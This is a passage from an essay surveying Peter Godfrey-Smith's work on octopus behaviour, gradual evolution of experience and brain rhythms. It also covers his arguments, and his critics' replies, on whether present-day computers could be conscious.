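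The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the tests treat every throw as independent. Two females made about two thirds of the throws, and one female made nine of the 17 hits in about an hour. Even if she was aiming, one animal's behaviour is little evidence about octopuses in general. A sequence from December 2016 adds some support for aiming. Over nearly four hours, a female threw material ten times, and five of the throws hit a male in the next den who had tried several times to mate with her. He ducked four times, at first after the throw and later before it, as if he had learned to recognise her preparations. But the researchers never saw an octopus throw anything back after being hit.

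### Experience by degrees

Watching octopuses cannot settle whether they feel anything, so Godfrey-Smith approaches the question through evolution. He does this in *Metazoa* (2020), whose title is the zoological name for animals, and in more technical papers. The fullest statement of his gradualism is the paper *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021).

Godfrey-Smith starts from materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical. Senses, nervous systems and behaviour evolved through long series of small changes. If experience is physical, it presumably evolved gradually too, so at some stages it must have been partly present. If experience had switched on at one moment while the biology changed smoothly, that would look like dualism, the view that the mind is something more than the physical body. A sudden start would fit materialism if the biology itself changed abruptly,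 as water does when it freezes. Godfrey-Smith accepts that such a change is possible, but he prefers to try to make sense of cases where experience is partly present.

Gradualism does not by itself imply that plants or bacteria are conscious, just as recognizing that height comes in degrees does not make more people tall. Experience also need not be ancient on this view, since it might have developed slowly but late, perhaps only in mammals.

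Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen gave the best-known argument against degrees of consciousness in 2016. They said that a creature is conscious if it has a subjective point of view, and that having one does not come in degrees, as health does. A creature either has a point of view or doesn't, just as a country either belongs to the United Nations or doesn't. On their view, a sedated person may be conscious of less than someone fully awake, but is not less conscious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers similarly argues that our concept of consciousness does not allow for partial cases.

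Godfrey-Smith agrees with Bayne and his co-authors that there is no single scale from less conscious to more conscious. But organisms also differ in complexity, which has many dimensions, each with degrees, and so doesn't give a single ranking. He adds that a point of view can be more or less definite. Against Carruthers, he says that concepts can change. People once thought that a thing was simply alive or not. Then they learned about viruses, which reproduce but have no metabolism of their own, and came to treat life as a cluster of capacities, some of which can be present without the others.

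The comparison with life shows that a sharp concept doesn't guarantee a sharp boundary in nature. It helps less with the intuition behind the objection, that even the faintest feeling is still a feeling. We can describe exactly what a virus has and lacks, but nobody can yet say what it would be for a feeling to be half there. Godfrey-Smith thinks the phrase "something it's like" misleads people here by suggesting an object that must either exist or not. This is a fair reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't yet explain a partial case, and he says that much of his account shows only how experience could have evolved.

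### Acting, sensing and a point of view

His account of this gradual development begins with action. Discussions of early nervous systems usually trace a path from the senses to behaviour, as when an animal detects food and moves towards it. In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) emphasised the path from behaviour to the senses. Reafference is any effect that an animal's own actions have on its senses, as opposed to exafference, which has outside causes.

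Almost anything that both moves and senses will experience reafference, which can make it hard to tell the effects of its own actions from outside events. A jellyfish's gravity sensors, for example, respond whether it turned itself or was tilted by a wave. Reafference is also useful, because an animal can act in order to find things out. A sponge pumps water through its body, and when cells that seem to sense the flow detect a drop, it contracts to expel whatever is blocking the channels.

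Some animals solve the problem with anatomy. The larva of one marine worm has flow sensors at the tip of its head, where its own swimming creates no current, so any flow they detect probably has another source. Other animals use a corollary discharge, an internal signal that registers what the animal is doing and adjusts its senses to match. Fish have organs along their sides that detect moving water. While a fish swims, signals from its nervous system make these organs less sensitive, and the effect can last while the fish glides with its muscles still. So the fish has to allow for the consequences of its movement as well as the command to move.

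An animal with this kind of circuit distinguishes the changes it senses that it caused from those it did not. It thereby treats itself as distinct from everything else and senses the world from its own position. Godfrey-Smith calls this having a point of view. Jékely and colleagues call the underlying organisation a "body-self" and say that it exists to different degrees, so an animal without nerves can have a partial one.

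The difficulty is that reafference is very common. Bacteria use their own movement to detect chemical gradients, and a nematode worm with about 300 neurons has circuits that compensate for its own actions. The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara responded in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* (2021) that only the more advanced form, with a specific neural signal, could accompany felt sensation. He thinks this requires at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and a third neuron between them, which is still a very minimal requirement.

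Godfrey-Smith does not treat reafference as sufficient. He adds a second ingredient, large-scale dynamic patterns, meaning slow electrical activity spread across a nervous system. His proposed history runs roughly as follows:

1. Single cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that serve their needs, which already gives them a thin sort of viewpoint.
2. Early animals evolve nerves, mainly to coordinate the movement of large bodies. In *Hydra*, a small relative of jellyfish, four separate nerve networks still handle different tasks.
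3. In animals with a left and a right side, activity becomes more integrated, and the senses can affect it at many points.
4. In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals start to hunt and flee from each other. Eyes and other long-distance senses improve, and animals track the effects of their own actions much more closely.

The integration in the third step is open to doubt. A friendly review of *Metazoa* on the blog Cognitive Wonderland lists the need to act in a unified way among the pieces that add up to human experience. But many complex animals are less unified than this suggests. They may handle different senses separately or divide tasks between the two sides of the brain, and an octopus's arms do a good deal on their own. Godfrey-Smith accepts that unity might have come late and that experience might not depend on it, though he thinks the opposite is more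 likely.

### Cortex, higher-order thought and learning

Many scientists and philosophers think experience needs much more than this. Some tie it to the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. Others tie it to a "global workspace" that makes selected information available across the brain, or to higher-order thought, meaning awareness of one's own mental states. Their main evidence comes from humans. People can guide a movement using visual information they are not conscious of, so skilled behaviour alone does not prove that an animal feels anything.

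In *Other Minds*, Godfrey-Smith called this family of theories the latecomer view. He defended the transformation view, on which simple kinds of experience, such as pain, came first and more sophisticated abilities later changed what experience is like. He supports it partly with David Armstrong's example of a driver who daydreams on a dull road, then "comes to" and realises that many miles have gone by. Some theorists say the road was outside the driver's experience until that moment. Godfrey-Smith thinks it was in the background, along with the seat, the driver's mood and the hours since lunch, because without these it would have felt different to be that driver. Attention and working memory explain what is in focus, but he thinks the broad background is older and more basic.

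He acknowledges that this observation could be wrong, since attention might switch between the road and a song too fast for anyone to notice. His reply challenges theories that allow only one thing into consciousness at a time, but it is weaker against theories that tie experience to the cortex. Someone who holds such a theory could accept everything he says about the driver and add that background experience needs a cortex too.

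He has a different argument against that position, which his former student Henry Shevlin named the specificity problem. He argues that we cannot tell from theories built on human brains what would count as an equivalent in an animal with a very different brain, even one that behaves as if it were stressed or in pain. Godfrey-Smith joined this dispute in 2016 with "Pain in Parallel", which criticizes the neuroscientist Brian Key's argument that fish cannot feel pain because they lack the necessary cortical structures. He also told Spiteri that higher-order theories make more sense as accounts of "consciousness" in its older, more demanding meaning than as accounts of feeling in general.

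Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends the latecomer view. He treats both views as accounts of experience as an adaptation, and holds that an evolutionary explanation must make clear what experience does for the organisms that have it. This is a reasonable demand if experience is an adaptation. In his 1996 book, Godfrey-Smith had assigned cognition a function, but in the gradualism paper he denied that experience has any particular function. He argued that once evolution has built something that acts as animals do, it has built something with a point of view, and no further benefit needs explaining. He and Lakhany therefore disagree partly about whether experience is an adaptation at all.

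The philosopher Jonathan Birch, the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka propose a more inclusive test, called unlimited associative learning. An animal passes if it can learn about new combinations of stimuli, connect events separated in time, build new associations on old ones, and revise what it has learned when something good turns bad. They argue that learning like this requires most of the features people associate with consciousness. They think vertebrates, some arthropods and octopuses probably qualify.

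Godfrey-Smith agrees with part of this view. He cites Ginsburg and Jablonka for the point that when activity spreads across a nervous system, many senses can affect the same state at once. But as a gradualist, he has reason not to use any single ability to divide animals that have experience from those that don't, since the relevant features have separate histories and may not always occur together. His position is still close to that of Birch and his colleagues, who treat such learning as positive evidence but do not conclude that an animal without it feels nothing. Their test is easier to apply in a laboratory, while his account better allows for animals that feel but learn poorly.

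### *Living on Earth* and the treatment of animals

The third book, *Living on Earth* (2024), turns from what animals experience to how living things change the planet. Its best-known example is the oxygen that early photosynthetic bacteria released into the air, which later made active animal life possible. The octopuses' shell bed is a small example of the same process. The 1996 book mostly explained minds by their environments, whereas *Living on Earth* gives a central place to how living things change their environments. Humans are the latest species to transform the planet, but unlike the bacteria, they can consider whether they should.

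In 2019, when several companies and research groups were trying to farm octopuses, Godfrey-Smith published two articles opposing the practice with the environmental scientist Jennifer Jacquet and the animal welfare researcher Becca Franks. Walter Sánchez-Suárez co-wrote one of them. Godfrey-Smith and his co-authors argued that because octopuses are carnivores, farming them would increase the demand for other sea animals as feed. This argument would hold even if octopuses felt nothing. They also argued that octopuses are badly suited to life in bare tanks because they are curious and habitually handle and explore objects. This second argument depends on octopuses' minds, and the fieldwork strengthens it by showing that crowded octopuses fight and drive each other away, which the loser could not escape in a tank.

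His 2023 essay in *Aeon*, "If Not Vegan, then What?", is about the choices of people who object to how most farm animals live but do not want to give up animal products entirely. In *Living on Earth* he condemns factory farming but defends some humane farming, in which an animal's life is good overall. Many vegans would answer that giving an animal a good life does not entitle anyone to kill it. Gradualism does not settle that dispute, and it makes it harder to decide how to treat farmed shrimp or insects, which may have only some of what makes up experience.

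## Why he doubts that present-day computers could be conscious

Studying animals has made Godfrey-Smith more willing to believe that an insect might feel something, but no more willing to believe that a computer might. He thinks people have more reason for moral caution about many simple animals than about any present-day computer, whatever program it runs. He disputes the usual reasons for thinking that hardware is irrelevant to minds, and he points to things that nervous systems do and computers do not.

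### Functionalism and the replacement argument

Functionalism is the view that a system has a mind because of how its parts and processes are organised and what they do. A functionalist might define pain as the state that injury tends to cause and that makes a creature distressed and keen to escape. Brain cells play this role in people, but the definition does not require them. Many functionalists therefore accept substrate neutrality, the claim that a system with the right organisation has a mind whatever it is made of. Perhaps the same mind could run on very different machines, as the same word processor can.

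In the most persuasive argument for substrate neutrality, surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with electronic devices that take in and send out signals exactly as the cells did. You would therefore keep talking and acting as before, and you would report that nothing had changed. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish during the replacement, while you went on insisting that everything looked as vivid as ever. Zenon Pylyshyn published an early version of this argument in 1980, and the philosopher David Chalmers developed it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

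Chalmers also imagines a switch that passes control of your body back and forth between your brain and an electronic duplicate. If the material mattered, your experience might appear and disappear without interrupting what you were doing. He finds it far more plausible that experience stays the same because the organisation does.

If the argument works, a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would be conscious. That would not imply that today's chatbots are conscious, since they are not organised like brains. But we would face much the same problem with chatbots as with flies, which is to find out how much of the relevant organisation each has.

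### Why a replaced brain would work differently

Godfrey-Smith denies that the surgeons could do what the story requires. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), a talk to a New York University program, he argued that sameness of function comes in degrees. If each electronic device takes a millisecond longer than the cell it replaced, a signal that passes through 20 of them arrives 20 milliseconds late. It may then no longer coincide with another signal, and a cell that needed both may not fire. He credits much of this line of thought to the philosopher Rosa Cao. She sat in on his philosophy of mind course at Harvard around 2006 and began challenging the assumption that biological detail is irrelevant.

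He agrees that a millisecond often makes no practical difference. But Chalmers's argument depends on nothing else changing, because a change in experience seems absurd only in that case. If the brain's workings and the person's behaviour both change slightly at each step, experience could too, and the small changes could add up to a large one. Godfrey-Smith thinks the differences in behaviour would be signs that the brain was working differently, and would not themselves remove the experience.

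Chalmers replied at the talk with a passage about random noise from his book. Suppose a cell given a certain input fires after a random delay of 9 to 11 milliseconds. A chip that always fires after 10.4 milliseconds does nothing the cell could not have done, so a close copy would be as good as the original.

Godfrey-Smith answered that this comparison covers only single operations. Neurons change with use and do not respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, so the rule the chip has to follow also keeps changing. He argued that the differences build up over time.

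This answer is only partly convincing. A designer could make chips that change with use. Two copies of one living brain would also drift apart if noise affected them differently, and nobody would expect either person's experience to fade. Godfrey-Smith's argument therefore works only if the chips would drift in ways that a living brain would not. This is plausible for ordinary chips, because engineers design them to change as little as possible in use, but this engineering claim needs its own evidence.

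Even some of his opponents think he is right about replacing neurons with chips. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), Pober and Schwitzgebel list some of what a chip would have to copy. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, nitric oxide passes freely through the membrane, and blood flow and supporting cells affect how the neuron behaves. They conclude that probably only another biological neuron could do all this.

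The New York University philosopher Ned Block objects instead that the argument begs the question, because experience might change even if behaviour stayed the same. Godfrey-Smith largely agrees but considers his own objection more basic, because anyone who grants that the system works in exactly the same way will find it hard to deny that it feels the same. He also accepts that defeating the argument only reopens the question of whether biological details matter, and does not disprove substrate neutrality.

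### Brain rhythms, and modelling them

Biological naturalism, a term John Searle coined in this sense, is the family of views on which biological details of nervous systems make a difference to whether a system is conscious. Godfrey-Smith sets out his version in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026). He thinks a brain does things that a computer does not do, however it is programmed. He does not think that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in consciousness just because they are made of different materials.

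When a neuron fires, it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire, mostly by releasing chemicals across the small gaps between them. Brains also have rhythms and other large-scale dynamic patterns, which an EEG can record through the skull. These patterns come from charged particles moving back and forth across the membranes of huge numbers of cells. The firing and the rhythms affect each other, but Godfrey-Smith argues that they are partly distinct. He hypothesizes that felt experience depends on the combination of the two.

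The brain's rhythms change during sleep, under anaesthesia, and between relaxed and attentive states. Many neuroscientists nevertheless regard them as a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Even pendulum clocks can synchronise. Godfrey-Smith gives more weight to the idea that rhythms coordinate cells in distant parts of the brain. In the late twentieth century, several neuroscientists suggested that fast rhythms bind an object's colour and shape into a single visual experience, though this remains very controversial.

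He also argues from ordinary experience. Many things besides the focus of attention contribute to how a moment feels, as with the daydreaming driver. Many influences likewise affect a brain's large-scale patterns at the same time, so he thinks these patterns have the right structure to explain experience. This resemblance does not by itself favour brains, because many inputs can also affect the state of a large computer program at the same time.

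A computer could simulate the rhythms by calculating numbers that represent them, but its own parts would not have those rhythms. A common comparison is that a computer simulating a storm does not get wet. Functionalists can answer that a computer simulating an adding machine really does add. Much of the dispute is about whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as with addition, or only represent it, as with rain.

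Godfrey-Smith concedes that cell-to-cell signalling, unlike the rhythms, can have a kind of physical reality in a computer. But a program on an ordinary chip usually stores its artificial neurons as numbers, just as it would store the rhythms. If that is enough to realise the network, he needs to explain why it is not enough to realise the rhythms.

### The evidence from flies

Much of his evidence comes from the Queensland laboratory of the neuroscientist Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fruit flies, which have roughly 200,000 neurons and no cortex. In a 2003 experiment that Godfrey-Smith described in his New York talk, van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded its brain activity. They found a slow wave and a faster response at 20 to 30 cycles per second (Hz), which is called the beta range in humans.

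The faster response varied with the object's shape and with reward, but not with how the object was lit against its background. The slower one showed the opposite pattern. In a sleep-like state, only the faster response shrank much. It therefore seemed to reflect the fly's interest in the object, not just the light reaching its eyes.

Grabowska, Jeans and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in the central brain of Drosophila are phase locked*, recorded from the central complex, a part of the fly's brain involved in navigation and decisions. They showed flies objects that flickered at different rates, all slower than the brain's 20–30 Hz rhythm. A fly's brain activity follows the flicker of the object it is attending to, so the researchers could tell which object that was. Flies usually attended to a large object over a small one. The researchers then paired the small object with a reward,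 using light to activate a reward circuit in genetically modified flies. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and their 20–30 Hz rhythm became aligned in time with its flicker.

This closely links the rhythm to attention, but it does not show that the rhythm causes attention. The researchers manipulated the reward circuit and did not alter the rhythm directly. The circuit may have shifted the fly's attention, and the rhythm may have changed only as a result of that shift. The circuit may also have affected much else. Van De Poll and van Swinderen, in *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* (2021), describe the circuit as an arousal system and report that activating it also drew flies to novel objects.

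Godfrey-Smith grants that changing the rhythm directly would be more convincing. Researchers have done something like this in people, who did better on memory tasks when an electrical device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised. But memory and attention are not the same as feeling, since a fly or a machine might select one object over another without feeling anything.

Block also pointed out that modern electric lights constantly expose people to flicker, which might disturb brain rhythms. He asked why we do not notice obvious effects if these rhythms matter so much to experience. In the talk, Godfrey-Smith answered, "Good question."

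Another puzzle is that jellyfish-like animals, which probably are not conscious, also have simple rhythms. Perhaps any nervous system will oscillate. Godfrey-Smith replies that the links between rhythms and sleep, anaesthesia and attention are also widespread. *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2024) adds an evolutionary argument. Arthropods, vertebrates and octopuses evolved complex behaviour separately, with very different brains, but all kept large-scale dynamic patterns. This makes a cortex look less essential. It is weaker evidence that the patterns produce experience, because a harmless by-product of having neurons could also persist in all three groups.

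### From metabolism to rhythms

Before he turned to rhythms, Godfrey-Smith started from the chemistry that keeps cells alive, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). At the scale of a few millionths of a millimetre, water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions, which is very unlike how familiar machines work. In a brain, signalling and metabolism are also hard to separate. Nitric oxide, for example, spreads among neurons, supporting cells and blood vessels, and affects how connections between neurons change.

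In that paper, he argued that there was no reason to think familiar kinds of AI system could have experience relevantly similar to ours, but he left open whether they could have some other kind of experience. He also rejected Searle's view that a computer's thinking is fake. He said that a robot can really perceive and learn, though it does so differently from an animal in many small ways.

By 2023 he had made large-scale dynamic patterns central to his account and combined them with a point of view, calling the result the "neural dynamics of subjectivity". He said that large language models have neither, and that robots with good senses come closer to having a point of view but their control systems are the wrong kind of hardware. He expected brain tissue grown in laboratories, and hybrids of living neurons and electronics, to raise practical problems sooner.

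Godfrey-Smith loosened his requirements for a conscious machine after 2016, when he held that it would have to carry out living activity. In his later work, the machine might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as animals. It would need physical rhythms of its own, with something like cell membranes at the nodes of its network, and the sizes and shapes of its parts would have to affect the rhythms. But he became firmer in his doubts about existing machines, and told the New York audience that "AI systems need new hardware."

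The 2026 essay is more tentative. He calls the account a hypothesis that probably contains some truth, and allows that other biological features may matter, such as the goal-directedness of single cells. He also suggests that biology may make a large difference to feeling but only a fine-grained one to intelligence, so a computer might be genuinely intelligent without feeling anything.

The online magazine IAI News published the essay as *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, with an introduction suggesting that perhaps only living brains can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith's own view is more limited: it counts against computers as people now build them, but it does not rule out every artificial system. *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, by the philosopher Bradford Saad, makes a point that applies to this view, that many views linking consciousness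 closely to biology leave out the link that matters most to whether AI consciousness is possible.

### Critics

The essay's published title drew a reply, *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, from Giulio Ruffini, who works on mathematical theories of the brain. Ruffini distinguishes three meanings of "computation": what digital computers do, what an idealised Turing machine can do, and a much broader relation between physical systems. In the broad sense, one system computes another if simplified descriptions of the two follow the same dynamics, so the ocean and a computer running a model of it compute each other. Brain rhythms are also computation in this sense, and denying that consciousness is computation amounts to denying that it is a physical process.

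Ruffini is right about the title, but this does not defeat the essay's argument. An ocean and a computer may share dynamics under some description, but the computer contains no water. Godfrey-Smith asks whether fitting the same description is enough for experience, and a broader definition of computation does not answer that question.

A more serious disagreement is about what rhythms are for. Ruffini thinks they help the brain compare predictions with incoming sensory data. He associates experience with systems that model the world, prefer some states to others and plan by considering alternatives. If rhythms matter only because they help with such work, a machine might do it in another way.

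In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) divides biological naturalists into two groups. Some think computers will never match certain broad abilities of conscious animals. Others think computers could match them all and still lack some fine-grained process that consciousness requires. Schwitzgebel tentatively puts Godfrey-Smith in the first group, but Godfrey-Smith's emphasis on fine-grained differences and his idea of intelligence without feeling fit the second much better.

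Schwitzgebel objects that the second group leaves consciousness with no psychological role. If two systems learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, we need a good argument for saying that only one of them feels anything. Godfrey-Smith can reply that rhythms coordinate attention and combine the senses in animals. That gives experience a role in animal minds, but it does not yet explain why a machine that did the same things by other means would feel nothing.

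Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober also argue from the likely existence of aliens. They estimate, very conservatively, that the observable universe has produced at least a thousand species able to communicate, cooperate and pursue goals in complex ways. They argue that some of these species probably have a different chemistry from ours, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only those with our chemistry were conscious. This does little to weaken Godfrey-Smith's position, because he does not insist on Earth's chemistry, and aliens with different amino acids might still have large-scale electrical rhythms. An intelligent alien without such rhythms would be a harder case for him. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober would assume that current chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, while Schwitzgebel is open to the possibility that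 they can.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who write about AI minds, challenge the other half of the account. They think a point of view would be easy to add to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. They may well be right, given how little Godfrey-Smith requires for a simple point of view in animals. But he would still say that such an agent lacks the brain dynamics, so the question of whether consciousness depends on brain rhythms would remain.

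Richard Dawkins came to the opposite conclusion from Godfrey-Smith in spring 2026. *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings* (Olson, 2026) recounts that he spent three days talking to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, showed it his unpublished novel and came away believing it was conscious. A Sorbonne lecture, *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, treats Godfrey-Smith's essay as one of the replies, but the essay appeared in March, the month before Dawkins published his, and does not mention him. Godfrey-Smith does not appear to have published a direct answer. He had already written in his 2024 paper that first impressions of behaviour are not enough to establish felt experience, even in an octopus.

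### Experiments that would help

The most useful experiment would test whether rhythms contribute to attention or experience. Researchers could disrupt a fly's 20–30 Hz rhythm without altering its reward circuit, and see whether it still attended to the more rewarding object. In people, they could alter rhythms through the scalp and ask volunteers what they saw and felt, as well as testing their memory. If large changes in the rhythms didn't affect experience, that would be strong evidence against Godfrey-Smith's hypothesis.

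A longer experiment could help resolve Godfrey-Smith's dispute with Chalmers about noise. Researchers could replace a few cells in small living circuits with chips and run them for months beside untouched circuits. Chalmers's reply would look strong if the altered circuits varied no more than the untouched ones, while Godfrey-Smith's would look strong if they drifted outside that range.

Engineers could also test how easily a language agent acquires a point of view by giving it a body and checking whether it learns to distinguish the effects of its own actions from other changes. If it did, the result would support Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on that point, but would not show that the agent felt anything.

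The hardest question to test is whether a system must have the rhythms themselves or only perform the same functions. The closest test would be to give a person an implant that reproduced the firing of cells in part of the brain without the diffuse electrical activity around them. If the person reported a change in experience while the firing elsewhere in the brain stayed the same, that would support Godfrey-Smith. If the person reported no change, functionalists would count that in their favour, but Block could reply that people might keep giving the same reports after the feeling had gone.
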